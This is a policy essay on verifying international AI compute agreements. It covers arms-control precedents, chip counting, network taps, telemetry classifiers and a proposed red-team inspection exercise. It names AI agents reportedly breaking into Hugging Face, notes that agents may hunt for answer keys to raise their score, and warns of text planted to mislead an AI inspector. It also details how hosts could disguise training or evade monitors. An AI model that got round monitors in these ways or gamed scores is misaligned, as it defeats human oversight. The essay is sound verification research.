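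A state that plans to cheat can already rehearse secretly at home, so not holding exercises would mainly keep the inspectors ignorant. This argument is weaker for a small state that could not afford its own rehearsals, or for a trick nobody had thought of before. Governments can reasonably test their most dangerous ideas alone and use joint exercises for procedures that both sides already know.

Secrecy can keep the results from cheats, but it also keeps them from outside researchers. The agency sent about 60 copies of its 1969 summary of the weapons test to American government offices. According to von Hippel, it declassified most of the report only after a freedom-of-information request. The full record runs to more than a thousand pages, yet Aftergood called the test "scarcely a footnote" in the history of nuclear weapons. For about 20 years, outside researchers could not check the test's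 results or learn from its mistakes.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article on verifying AI agreements, Daley (2026) suggests a compromise. A panel with security clearances, or one that both sides trust, would examine the sensitive tests, keep the methods secret, and publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. Knowing how many fakes inspectors caught would help a cheat far less than having the blueprints of the ones they missed.

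### Do they help opponents of a treaty?

Opponents of a treaty can still quote published results selectively. The claim that inspectors missed 180 of 187 deceptions in 1967 is true and sounds damning, but it omits that the host controlled the laboratory and that inspectors could have used their own.

Daley describes the dispute over how easily a country could cheat on a complete nuclear test ban. Setting off an underground explosion in a large cavity reduces its seismic signal. The method is real, but how well it would work in practice depends on the geology, the construction of the cavity and whether anything leaks out. Opponents of the ban chose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and argued that any remaining possibility of it was unacceptable. Supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of getting caught.

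Opponents didn't need an exercise to make this argument, but without one supporters can offer little in reply except different assumptions. A test can replace some of the assumptions with measurements, such as how many people the trick requires and what signs it leaves. Supporters can also misuse results, as the head of the test ban organisation did when he called hiding an explosion "absolutely hopeless" after a single exercise.

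Daley recommends that the parties agree beforehand on which threats to test, disclose who paid for the tests, have others repeat them independently, and publish confidence intervals. These are sensible precautions, but the parties should also agree beforehand on what detection rate would be good enough. Otherwise, each side can wait for the results and then choose a standard that the inspectors have just met or just missed.

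A government can also use testing to stall. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many inspections a complete test ban needed. Daley argues that both sides' numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept and did not come from technical experts. Better field tests could not have settled how much risk either government should take, so officials who ask for another test in such a dispute may be avoiding the decision.

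Testing can also help prepare for an agreement. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and trying out ideas that later became part of the test ban treaty's monitoring system. But testing can delay an agreement, and even a single field test can take years. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency began work on the 1967 test in 1965 and finished its report in January 1969. Negotiators can limit the delay by holding talks during the tests and setting a date after which they will go ahead with whatever results they have.

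## What has been tested so far for AI agreements?

Researchers have tested some of the checks proposed for an AI agreement, mostly in laboratories and on a few chips. In the most thorough test, two researchers built software to recognise AI training and then tried to evade it. The software detected most of the training they disguised, but they assumed that a host could not tamper with the readings.

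Two searches found no field exercise for an AI agreement, with or without a simulated cheater. One was a web search for tabletop games and simulated inspections, and the other was a search of research papers since September 2025 for red-team and field trials. The searches did not cover news reports, trials of chip location or tests of image-recognition software against physical decoys, so they may have missed some of these.

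### What inspectors would have to confirm

Companies build advanced AI systems in data centres that hold thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is using the finished model, for example to answer questions. Many proposals would limit or ban training above a certain amount of computation but allow inference.

Inspectors would then have to confirm that the chips are where the host says they are, that the host is not using them for forbidden training, and that it has no large undeclared site. Forbidden training is probably the hardest to rule out because, as at the German chemical plant, the same equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work.

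### Counting and locating chips

The simplest check is to send inspectors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI, believes inspections could start almost immediately. According to MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods, inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and set up cameras. They could also compare serial numbers with a register of chips manufacturers have sold, which would make it harder for a host to show the same chips at two sites.

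Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a fraction p of the declared chips are missing and inspectors check n at random, then:

chance of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time, however large the site. The sample would not cover chips the host never declared.

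*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspections as "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The rating is based on existing technology and on precedents such as nuclear inspections. A trial visit might still reveal practical problems. During one such visit, Norwegian inspectors had 75 minutes in a British building and spent much of that time changing their clothes.

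Servers in several known places could also check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A host can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster. The method fails if a different device can answer in the chip's name. MIRI warns that current chips' security features would not stop a well-resourced attacker from faking a location in this way.

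### Checking what the chips are doing

Training and inference leave different physical traces. Inference runs each piece of text through the model once. Training does the same, then makes a second pass to work out how to adjust the model, which takes about twice as much computation as the first. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy on the same text. Large training runs also need fast connections between chips. Inspectors could monitor power and network traffic for these patterns, or a treaty could limit the speed of the connections.

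A more demanding method is to repeat some of the host's computations. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper of June 2026, describes how this could work between rival states:

1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside world. They reduce it to hashes, short codes that reveal nothing about the data but would change if the data changed.
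2. The inspectors receive only the hashes. The host keeps the data and declares what the servers were doing.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the host must supply the matching data to a sealed room inside its own data centre.
4. In that room, computers belonging to each side repeat the declared work and check that it gives the same result.
5. The inspectors learn the verdict only if the computers agree.

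A host that cannot produce matching data fails the check. If the repeated work gives a different result, the host may have lied or a technical fault may have occurred.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a host could still run a secret job, but the taps would make it very hard to get the results out of the building unnoticed. This would work only if guards and sensors kept data from leaving by other routes, such as radio signals or the power lines.

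Under the same sampling formula, inspectors would need to repeat about 300 jobs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration if 1 percent of declarations were false, and about 3,000 if 0.1 percent were. A large forbidden training run would occupy many chips for a long time, so a sample would probably include part of it. A host that occasionally used a permitted model for a forbidden purpose would be much harder to catch.

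False alarms could be a serious problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. Even if only one check in a million failed for an innocent reason, inspectors would have a few unexplained mismatches to investigate every day, and a host might pass off a real violation as another fault. Cankaya therefore wants tests to identify the usual causes of false alarms, and a procedure agreed in advance for investigating them.

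### Searching for undeclared sites

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to look for a secret data centre. Satellites could photograph cooling equipment and detect heat. Analysts could look for unexplained electricity use or trace chips through customs and financial records, and employees could report a site. A host could respond by concealing the building, disguising it as another kind of facility or splitting the chips among smaller sites.

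It is uncertain how small a site these methods could find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of such checks, uses a figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips). That many H100s would draw up to about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. The overview acknowledges that the figure comes from a single analysis and does not establish the smallest detectable site. It also says that researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

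Wasil and colleagues suggest using machine learning to search satellite images. This could save analysts a lot of time, but software that recognises ordinary data centres may miss deliberately hidden ones. A useful test would include disguised sites and decoys as well as ordinary buildings.

### A classifier against a simulated cheater

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether inspectors could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. The readings do not reveal the model or its data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, in machines with up to eight chips each. The runs included ordinary training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing. In 421 runs, the researchers disguised training as something else.

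The researchers played both sides over five rounds. In each round, they devised disguises to fool the current classifier (the software that sorts the runs), then retrained it. By the end, they had 20 families of disguises. The ranges in the table show how much results varied between disguises.

| Round | New type of disguise | Caught by the previous classifier | Caught after retraining, if the disguise was still unfamiliar |
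|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how hard the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading the work across chips | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

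The classifier always caught disguises it had been trained on. Treaty inspectors could not count on having trained it on the disguise a host was using, because a host that had fooled them would not tell them afterwards. The last column is therefore more useful. It shows how the classifier did when Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises out of the training data and tested it on that family. This is a good way to simulate an unfamiliar trick, but the same two people invented all 20 families, and a foreign government might think of a disguise less like the others.

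In the last round, the simulated cheater could study the classifier's inner workings. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from a regulator. Under an international agreement, it could be normal, because a host would probably insist on examining any software that monitored its data centres, as the British hosts insisted on a say in checking the inspectors' equipment. The host could then choose its best disguise, and in the test the existing classifier caught the most effective disguise only 6 percent of the time.

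Across all runs, the classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It detected 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. If only 1 percent of the work at a site were training, about a quarter of the work it flagged would be training. Inspectors could adjust the classifier to raise fewer false alarms, but they would then miss more training.

The most important limitation is that the host could not alter the readings. In the American test of 1967, altering materials and instruments worked best for the host. Rahman and Tajdari state that their results depend on chips with tamper-resistant readings and a secure way of sending them. Nobody seems to have shown that such chips could resist a government. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, the call for a research meeting in May 2026, listed which signals a host cannot fake as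 an open problem.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that monitors have a lasting advantage because a host cannot train a model without spending more energy than inference would. But this holds only for the same amount of text, so inspectors would need to know how much text the chips had processed. Otherwise, a host could explain the extra energy by claiming to have done three times as much inference. Network taps might expose such a claim, which is a good reason to test them together with energy measurements.

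Rahman works for MIRI, which presumably wants to show that governments can verify a halt. But the two researchers have published the code for their workloads and invited others to defeat the classifier, so outsiders can check whether the test was too easy.

### Other prototypes

Researchers have also built parts of a system for repeating computations. Even an honest repetition can give slightly different results, because chips round numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which they add them. Cankaya reports reproducing a 4-billion-parameter language model's calculations exactly by tracking details such as the type of chip and the number of requests it handled at once. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of the May meeting, describes another prototype for this problem. Exact repetition would remove one source of false alarms, but it has yet to work on the largest models in a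 busy data centre.

Zero-knowledge proofs might avoid the need for a sealed room, because they let a host prove that a computation produced a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. Cankaya cites a test in which one chip took 803 seconds to produce a proof for a single pass of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 300 proofs would take one chip nearly three days. That may be practical for random checks, but these proofs do not yet reproduce the chips' rounding exactly.

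Inspectors could also check that a chip's memory holds nothing secret. They would fill it with random data and then ask for small pieces at unpredictable moments. If the host had moved the random data elsewhere to make room for something else, the reply should take longer, because reading a server's own memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds and fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet detected this difference by timing replies over a network.

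| Work | What researchers tried | Simulated cheater |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Recognising training from chip readings | Yes, the researchers themselves |
| Cankaya | Repeating a model's calculations exactly | None mentioned |
| Amodo Design, an engineering company | Early tests of wiping memory | None mentioned |
| Nuriyev and Kulp | First measurements of the power patterns of AI chips | None mentioned |
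| Hausenloy and Li | An AI inspector that judges the type of work and the size of the model from chip readings | None mentioned |

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* also uses power readings from a single chip, to compare language model training with inference and with training other kinds of model. Such tests are useful for finding signals, but they don't establish whether the signals survive deliberate disguise. If the inspector is an AI, a host could also plant text in the data to mislead it.

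RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes the closest tabletop games, three sessions about criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks. The games did not involve inspections. Participants discussed when the attacks would become a national crisis and how a government could act against a company it had funded. A government whose leading AI company had broken a treaty would face a similar conflict of interest, so such games could help prepare for the politics after an inspection.

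### Ready now or in five years?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford University report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules about computation in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort. This is compatible with MIRI's claim that inspections could start almost immediately, because MIRI is talking about counting chips, while the Oxford report is about checking what chips compute without revealing secrets.

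The Oxford report also makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that treaties may cover secret military uses. It suggests that engineers might design, build and install monitoring devices outside the chips in as little as several months. A complete system would take longer because it would also need hardware inspections and a neutral data centre that all sides trust.

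Cankaya tries to save time by avoiding any digital device that both sides must trust. He points out that nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build such devices and have succeeded only with very simple ones. Information barriers face the same problem. In his design, each side relies on its own computers, and both sides inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy the traffic. The design is promising, but engineers still have to build the whole system and let someone attack it.

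*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls inspections deployable now, but it also cites a scale of AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and monitoring for active deception. The scale's designers consider its highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could therefore visit a data centre soon, but without a reliable way to catch a host that had prepared for them.

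More access could make up for some of the missing technology. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires hosts to switch off chips when inspectors cannot be sure how they are being used. Inspectors or other approved monitors would then check that the chips stayed off. This is much easier than verifying how chips are used, since a chip without power cannot train anything, but the host would lose the permitted uses of those chips too. Governments that want a complete halt could therefore rely on simpler checks than governments that want to keep most of their data centres running.

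### Who has asked for tests?

In 2024 Wasil and colleagues put red-team exercises first on their list of future work, asking researchers to study how an adversary might evade a verification system and to develop countermeasures. Researchers could do much of this at a desk, so it would not necessarily require a field exercise. The Oxford report suggests repeated contests, such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws in a proposal. These would attract a wider range of attackers than a single research team could provide, though people may not be willing to reveal their best ideas for a prize.

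Cankaya wants critics to attack his design on paper first, then in the laboratory. From the first prototype onwards, a red team would try to run undeclared work on monitored chips at a significant scale and get the results out. This would test the whole system, including the guards and cables, instead of one classifier.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 article from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose a new inspectorate but do not discuss trial inspections or red-team tests. The inspectorate would continuously monitor data on electricity, chip exports and computing services, and send inspectors to investigate anomalies. Some anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This could prevent the reluctance that has left challenge inspections under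 the Chemical Weapons Convention unused.

Automatic triggers would send inspectors out on every false alarm, however. If the system monitored 1,000 honest sites and raised a false alarm at each one once every three years (both figures are invented), inspectors would make a needless visit almost every day. The inspectorate would need to measure the false alarm rate before switching on the triggers.

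Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect that inspection rules will need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Test results could become outdated just as quickly, so a large exercise every 6 to 12 years, like those for the nuclear test ban, would not be enough. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early and giving it the authority to close gaps when governments become willing. Regular tests would help find those gaps.

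## How could an exercise be staged for an AI agreement?

Organisers could start with a small rented cluster of AI chips and an invented treaty. The host would secretly break the treaty in half of 240 one-day trials, and inspectors would judge each trial without knowing how many were honest. The trials would probably cost a few million dollars and measure how often inspectors catch forbidden training. A search for a secret data centre in a large country would be much harder to stage, and organisers could probably afford it only once.

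This proposed design combines features of the earlier exercises. Nobody appears to have tried it, and its team sizes, budgets and rental prices are only illustrative.

### A treaty short enough to test

Daley suggests a demanding test case for the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and let the other side monitor it. An exercise could use a smaller version that measures computation in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour):

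1. The host declares the serial number and location of every AI chip it has.
2. The host declares any training run of more than 500 chip-hours before it starts. Undeclared runs above this limit are forbidden.
3. The host may do any amount of inference and any training below the limit, but it must log all its work.
4. Inspectors may check these declarations at an agreed access level. The host may shield its models, data and customers, but must then show in some other way that it is complying.

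Even this short text has a loophole. A host could train a model for 400 chip-hours, save it, train the saved copy for another 400 and claim to have done two small runs. The treaty should count these as one run. Organisers should look for such gaps in a tabletop game, or the teams may finish a trial and disagree about whether the host cheated.

### A rented cluster first

A working data centre is a poor place to begin, because the exercise could interrupt customers' work and expose their data to the inspectors. A retired cluster avoids these problems and is cheap, but results from old chips may not hold for new ones. Renting current chips in a room that no other customer uses is probably the best compromise.

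Organisers could rent 512 chips and divide them into eight groups of 64, each representing a separate data centre, so that eight trials could run at once. These trials would show whether the inspectors' methods work against someone trying to defeat them, but not whether inspectors could cope with a real data centre, which has thousands of chips.

### What inspectors may see

The four access levels build on each other, as they did in 1967.

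| Access level | What inspectors get | What they might notice | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | The chip register, invoices, electricity bills and work log | Figures that do not match | Suppliers and spending |
| Power and network | Readings from their own meters | Training logged as inference | When the host is busy and how it connects its chips |
| Physical count | Entry to the rooms, with a check of serial numbers | Extra or missing chips | The layout of the servers and cooling |
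| Re-running samples | Repeats of randomly chosen jobs in a sealed room | False entries in the log | Details of the models, if the room leaks |

The order assumes that hosts will object least to the first level and most to the last. This may be wrong, because a company might object less to one visit to its server room than to a meter that runs all year. Counting the secrets exposed at each level during the trials would help settle this.

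Each team should work at one level only, so that practice does not blur the effect of access as it did in 1967.

### Three ways to cheat

The simplest violation is to have more chips than declared. The host could hide a server behind a false wall, or give two chips the same serial number. A hidden server's chips would not be on the declared list, so inspectors would have to search the rooms or notice the extra power use.

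In the second kind of violation, the host runs forbidden training and logs it as permitted work. This is easy to stage because the host only has to change its software, so all 240 trials on the rented cluster should test it.

The third is an undeclared second site. Cankaya and colleagues place undeclared chips outside the scope of their network taps, so this violation would need a separate test even if the taps worked perfectly. In a small trial, the second site could be another rented room in a different city. Inspectors at the first site might find traces of it, such as unexplained traffic or an invoice for too many chips.

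Honest hosts should have problems too, so in both honest and dishonest trials the control team could plant a mistyped serial number, a faulty cable or a gap in the log. Cankaya proposes that the host reveal more at each stage of an investigation until the two sides can attribute an anomaly to error or malice. The planted faults would show how often this procedure gives the right answer.

### Drawing lots and sealing the record

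For each access level, the control team prepares 60 sealed cards, 30 with instructions for the host to comply and 30 with instructions to cheat. The team shuffles the cards and opens one before each trial. It does not tell the inspectors how many cards are of each kind, or whether their earlier verdicts were right. If the inspectors knew that the host cheats in half the trials, they could adjust their verdicts to match.

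The cards should also tell the host how to behave, since friendliness may have swayed the inspectors in the British and Norwegian exercises. Half the cheating hosts and half the honest ones could be friendly, and the rest guarded. This would give 60 trials of each combination across the four levels, enough to show whether inspectors miss more cheating when the host is friendly.

Preparations have to look the same in every trial. If technicians work behind closed doors only before the host cheats, inspectors may learn to infer cheating from the closed doors instead of from their checks of the chips. In honest trials, the same number of technicians should spend the same amount of time behind closed doors doing harmless work.

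Before each trial, the control team writes down exactly what the host will do and adds a long random number. It then gives both sides a hash of this text, a short code like those network taps would produce. After the last trial, it publishes the text and the number so that anyone can check that they produce the same code. Without the random number, inspectors could compute the codes for the few likely texts and find the match. If the host makes a mistake in carrying out its plan, the control team immediately writes a correction and commits to it in the same way.

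### Giving the cheats time and money

The cheating team might have six full-time members, $500,000 for equipment and six months to try its disguises on practice inspectors. It should also have copies of the inspectors' meters and software. Cankaya warns that a government could secretly build a replica of the whole monitoring system and use only the attacks that worked reliably against the replica.

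A second team with a tenth of the budget could play half of the cheating hosts. If it hid its cheating as well as the first team did, money would seem to matter little. If it did much worse, a government with a thousand times the budget might do much better than either team, and negotiators should be careful about relying on the exercise's detection rate.

Cheats in an exercise also have less to lose than a government. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography, according to which cheating does not pay if:

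chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

For example, if the penalty for getting caught were 20 times what a government hoped to gain, any chance of detection above 5 percent should deter it. Organisers could imitate this by paying the cheating team for every hidden chip-hour and taking back much more whenever inspectors catch it. A group of 64 chips provides 1,536 chip-hours a day, and a cautious team might hide only 600 of those chip-hours, just over the treaty limit. The results would show how much forbidden training a host can hide as well as how often it succeeds. Cankaya lists how much hidden training would matter as an open question.

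### Keeping score

Inspectors should give one of three verdicts: the host complied, it cheated, or they cannot tell. "Cannot tell" would count as a miss if the host cheated, but not as a false accusation if it was honest. The organisers should publish the "cannot tell" verdicts separately, because a team that always gave that verdict would never accuse anyone falsely but would never catch a cheater either.

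Inspectors should give a reason for each accusation. An inspector who accuses a cheating host because of a harmless faulty cable is right only by luck, so the organisers should report how many detections had the right explanation.

The control team should also record how much of the forbidden run remained at each detection. Daley argues that inspectors who find a run only after the host has trained and copied the model provide information but no warning.

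As in 1967, security specialists, in this case the cluster operator's own staff, would follow the inspectors and list the secrets they could have learned. A rented cluster has few real secrets, so the control team could invent some, such as the size of a model or the number of customers. Afterwards, analysts would read the inspectors' notes and try to guess each one. If a secret had four equally likely values, the analysts would be right 25 percent of the time by chance, and a much higher score would mean that the inspections leaked it.

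These analysts should have the notes from all the trials at once. Daley warns that many individually harmless answers, combined with each other and with outside data, could reveal how a laboratory works or how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. A count after a single visit would miss anything revealed only by combining answers from several visits.

The last score is the cost in staff hours, equipment and lost computing time. Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept monitoring only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

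### How many trials, and at what price

If inspectors catch 27 of 30 cheating hosts, their detection rate is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 73 to 98 percent. Testing four access levels with even this much precision would therefore take 120 cheating trials, plus about 120 honest ones. If inspectors made no false accusations in 30 honest trials, the interval for their false alarm rate would still run from zero to about 12 percent.

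Thirty trials per level would easily distinguish a level where inspectors catch 90 percent of cheats from one where they catch 50 percent, but could not reliably distinguish 90 percent from 80 percent.

The sponsors should set a pass mark beforehand. They might require the lower end of the interval to be above 70 percent, in which case 27 detections out of 30 would pass and 26 would fail.

Dividing the 30 cheating trials among the three kinds of violation would leave only ten of each. Nine detections out of ten give an interval of about 55 to nearly 100 percent, which is too wide to be much use. This is another reason to test only disguised training at this stage. The physical count may add little in these trials, since a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Organisers short of money could save that level for trials with hidden chips.

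If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, a trial that uses 64 chips for 24 hours would cost about $4,600, and 240 trials would cost about $1.1 million. If eight trials ran at a time, all 240 would take 30 days.

The inspectors could cost more than the chips. Using three people for each trial would take 720 person-days, or a little over three years of work for one person. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The work would cost about $400,000 at a salary of $130,000 and about $1.6 million at a salary of $500,000.

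With eight teams, only two would work at each level, so one good team could make its level look better than it is. Organisers could reduce this problem by recording the evidence from each trial and having other teams judge it later. This would work well for records, meter readings and repeated jobs, but less well for a physical search, where inspectors decide which doors to open. More verdicts on the same trials would also give organisers no new information about how good the disguises were.

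### From a tabletop game to a national search

The 240 trials would come in the middle of a longer series, ordered so that organisers find most mistakes while they are still easy to fix.

| Stage | What it tests | Simulated cheater | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop game | Loopholes, disputes and who may decide what | On paper | Several |
| Bench tests | Single meters and programs, on a few chips | Yes | Thousands |
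| Rented cluster | Disguised training | In half the trials | 240 |
| Retired data centre | Hidden chips | In half the trials | About 60 |
| Working data centre | A whole inspection, from the announcement to the report | By lot | Two to four |
| National search | An undeclared site | Yes, with decoys | One |

Moving servers around a retired data centre takes hours, but a small crew could do it once or twice a day. A visit to a working data centre would need lawyers, escorts, safety rules and a large inspection team. A handful of such visits would be too few to give a useful estimate of the detection rate, but they would reveal practical problems, as the Norwegians' visit to a British site did.

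For the national search, someone has to hide a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100 chips would cost far too much to build for an exercise. Organisers could instead fill a warehouse with load banks, machines that test generators by turning their electricity into heat. Drawing 7 megawatts for 30 days would use about 5 million kilowatt-hours and cost about $500,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour.

Satellites and power companies might detect the heat and the electricity use. But a load bank has no chip deliveries, network traffic or employees who might talk, so the control team would have to invent realistic evidence of these, as the control team in Jordan did with the gas.

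The same method could test more unusual hiding places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a cluster on the seabed. A submerged heater would be a cheap way to test some of these signs in real water.

Organisers can also repeat parts of the search. For example, analysts could look for known data centres in old satellite images of regions they have never studied, with factories and warehouses as the honest sites.

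### How AI differs from warheads

A host needs days to move a warhead or clean a chemical laboratory, but it can replace a forbidden computing job with a permitted one within hours. If the host stops its forbidden training when inspectors announce a visit, they may find nothing wrong when they arrive. Inspectors therefore need evidence from before the visit, such as hashes or meter readings that the host cannot change later. In some trials, the host should get a few hours' warning so that the organisers can measure how much the warning helps it.

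Work can also move between sites. A host could train a model at one site on Monday and at another on Tuesday, and stay below the limit at both. At least some trials should therefore link two or three groups of chips, with inspectors at only one of them.

Unlike a warhead, a model can be stolen by copying it, with nothing going missing, so the seals and room sweeps of the British and Norwegian exercises would prove little about a model file. Inspectors could confirm that a host had deleted a model from the cluster, but not that it had kept no copy elsewhere. A treaty that depended on destroying models would therefore be much harder to test than one that limits training.

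The results would also go out of date quickly, because a new chip may use power differently and a new training method may need less traffic between chips. The organisers should name the chips and software they used, and repeat a small set of trials whenever either changes much. Daley recommends short cycles of testing for a similar reason.

A team can run a disguised training job hundreds of times, whereas a convincing fake warhead takes months to build. Organisers could therefore measure detection rates better for AI inspections than anyone ever has for warhead inspections.

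### If AI agents play

Either team might use AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. Agents could invent disguises faster than people can, or read logs too long for any human inspector. A government would probably use them for both, so an exercise without them might soon be out of date.

They also need careful containment, because an agent ordered to hide forbidden work and get the results out of a building is doing something that would be dangerous anywhere else. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in the summer of 2026, agents of the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, and that a wave of similar admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website.

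The cluster should therefore have no connection to the internet during these trials. The organisers can simulate outside traffic on a closed network and withhold real passwords, customer data and money from the agents. People should approve any action that affects something outside the cluster, and they should be able to cut the cluster's power. The organisers should keep the ground truth on paper or on a computer that the agents cannot reach, since an agent may look for the answers to get a better score.

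Another risk is that inspectors may rely on AI agents whose judgement is worse than their own. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than that of human researchers. An exercise could measure this difference by having people and agents separately judge the same recorded trials.

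### Who could host it?

Some AI companies have recently begun to admit outside evaluators. In October 2026 the American company Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company can require cuts only in narrow categories that it fixed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it finds the cuts excessive. The team cannot see customer data, conversations with lawyers or, in most cases, the design of the models. These rules are a form of managed access, and an exercise could borrow many of them.

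On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the company's own programme with four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

Critics say that OpenAI keeps too much control. Its assessors cannot read internal messages between employees, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen them. But a host that approves every interview can keep inspectors away from a technician who might reveal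 something, as one did in 1967. An exercise should let inspectors choose at least some of the people they question.

These assessments examine the safety of AI models, not compliance with a treaty, and the published accounts do not mention a planted violation. A company could easily add one by having a few managers secretly start a harmless training run, log it as something else and wait to see whether the assessors notice. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a company's claims about safety. They could do the same with claims about how much training the company has done.

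A cloud company, a national laboratory or a university with a retired supercomputer could also host an exercise. The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would suit later exercises, but somebody would have to build it first.

### Who could pay?

Governments have paid for similar work. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the United States fund regular exercises in which experts try to compromise AI systems at leading companies. It cites Eligible Receiver, a secret 1997 American exercise in which a government team attacked military networks and infrastructure with publicly available tools and found the defences inadequate. Eligible Receiver tested defences against intruders, so it is a better precedent for government funding than for trial inspections.

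A single sponsor could underfund the cheating team if it wants a treaty, or the inspectors if it opposes one. Having a different sponsor for each team, and a third for the control team, would be safer. AI companies could lend chips, but should not choose the violations or score the results.

### What could Washington and Beijing do?

The American and Chinese governments are talking about AI but, as far as their public statements show, not about inspections. In September 2026 they agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed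 on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the presidents announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

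American export controls would also complicate a joint exercise. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the United States moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries. A Chinese team might therefore need special permission to use a rented cluster. An exercise on older chips would be easier to arrange, but its results would be less useful.

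Daley suggests starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Each country could run the same trials at home, under the same treaty and scoring rules, and compare the results. Neither would have to let in the other's inspectors or reveal its best disguises. But each would be inspecting its own people, as in 1967, and could exaggerate its results. Exchanging a few recorded trials, with the answers sealed, would let each side test its inspectors against the other's disguises.

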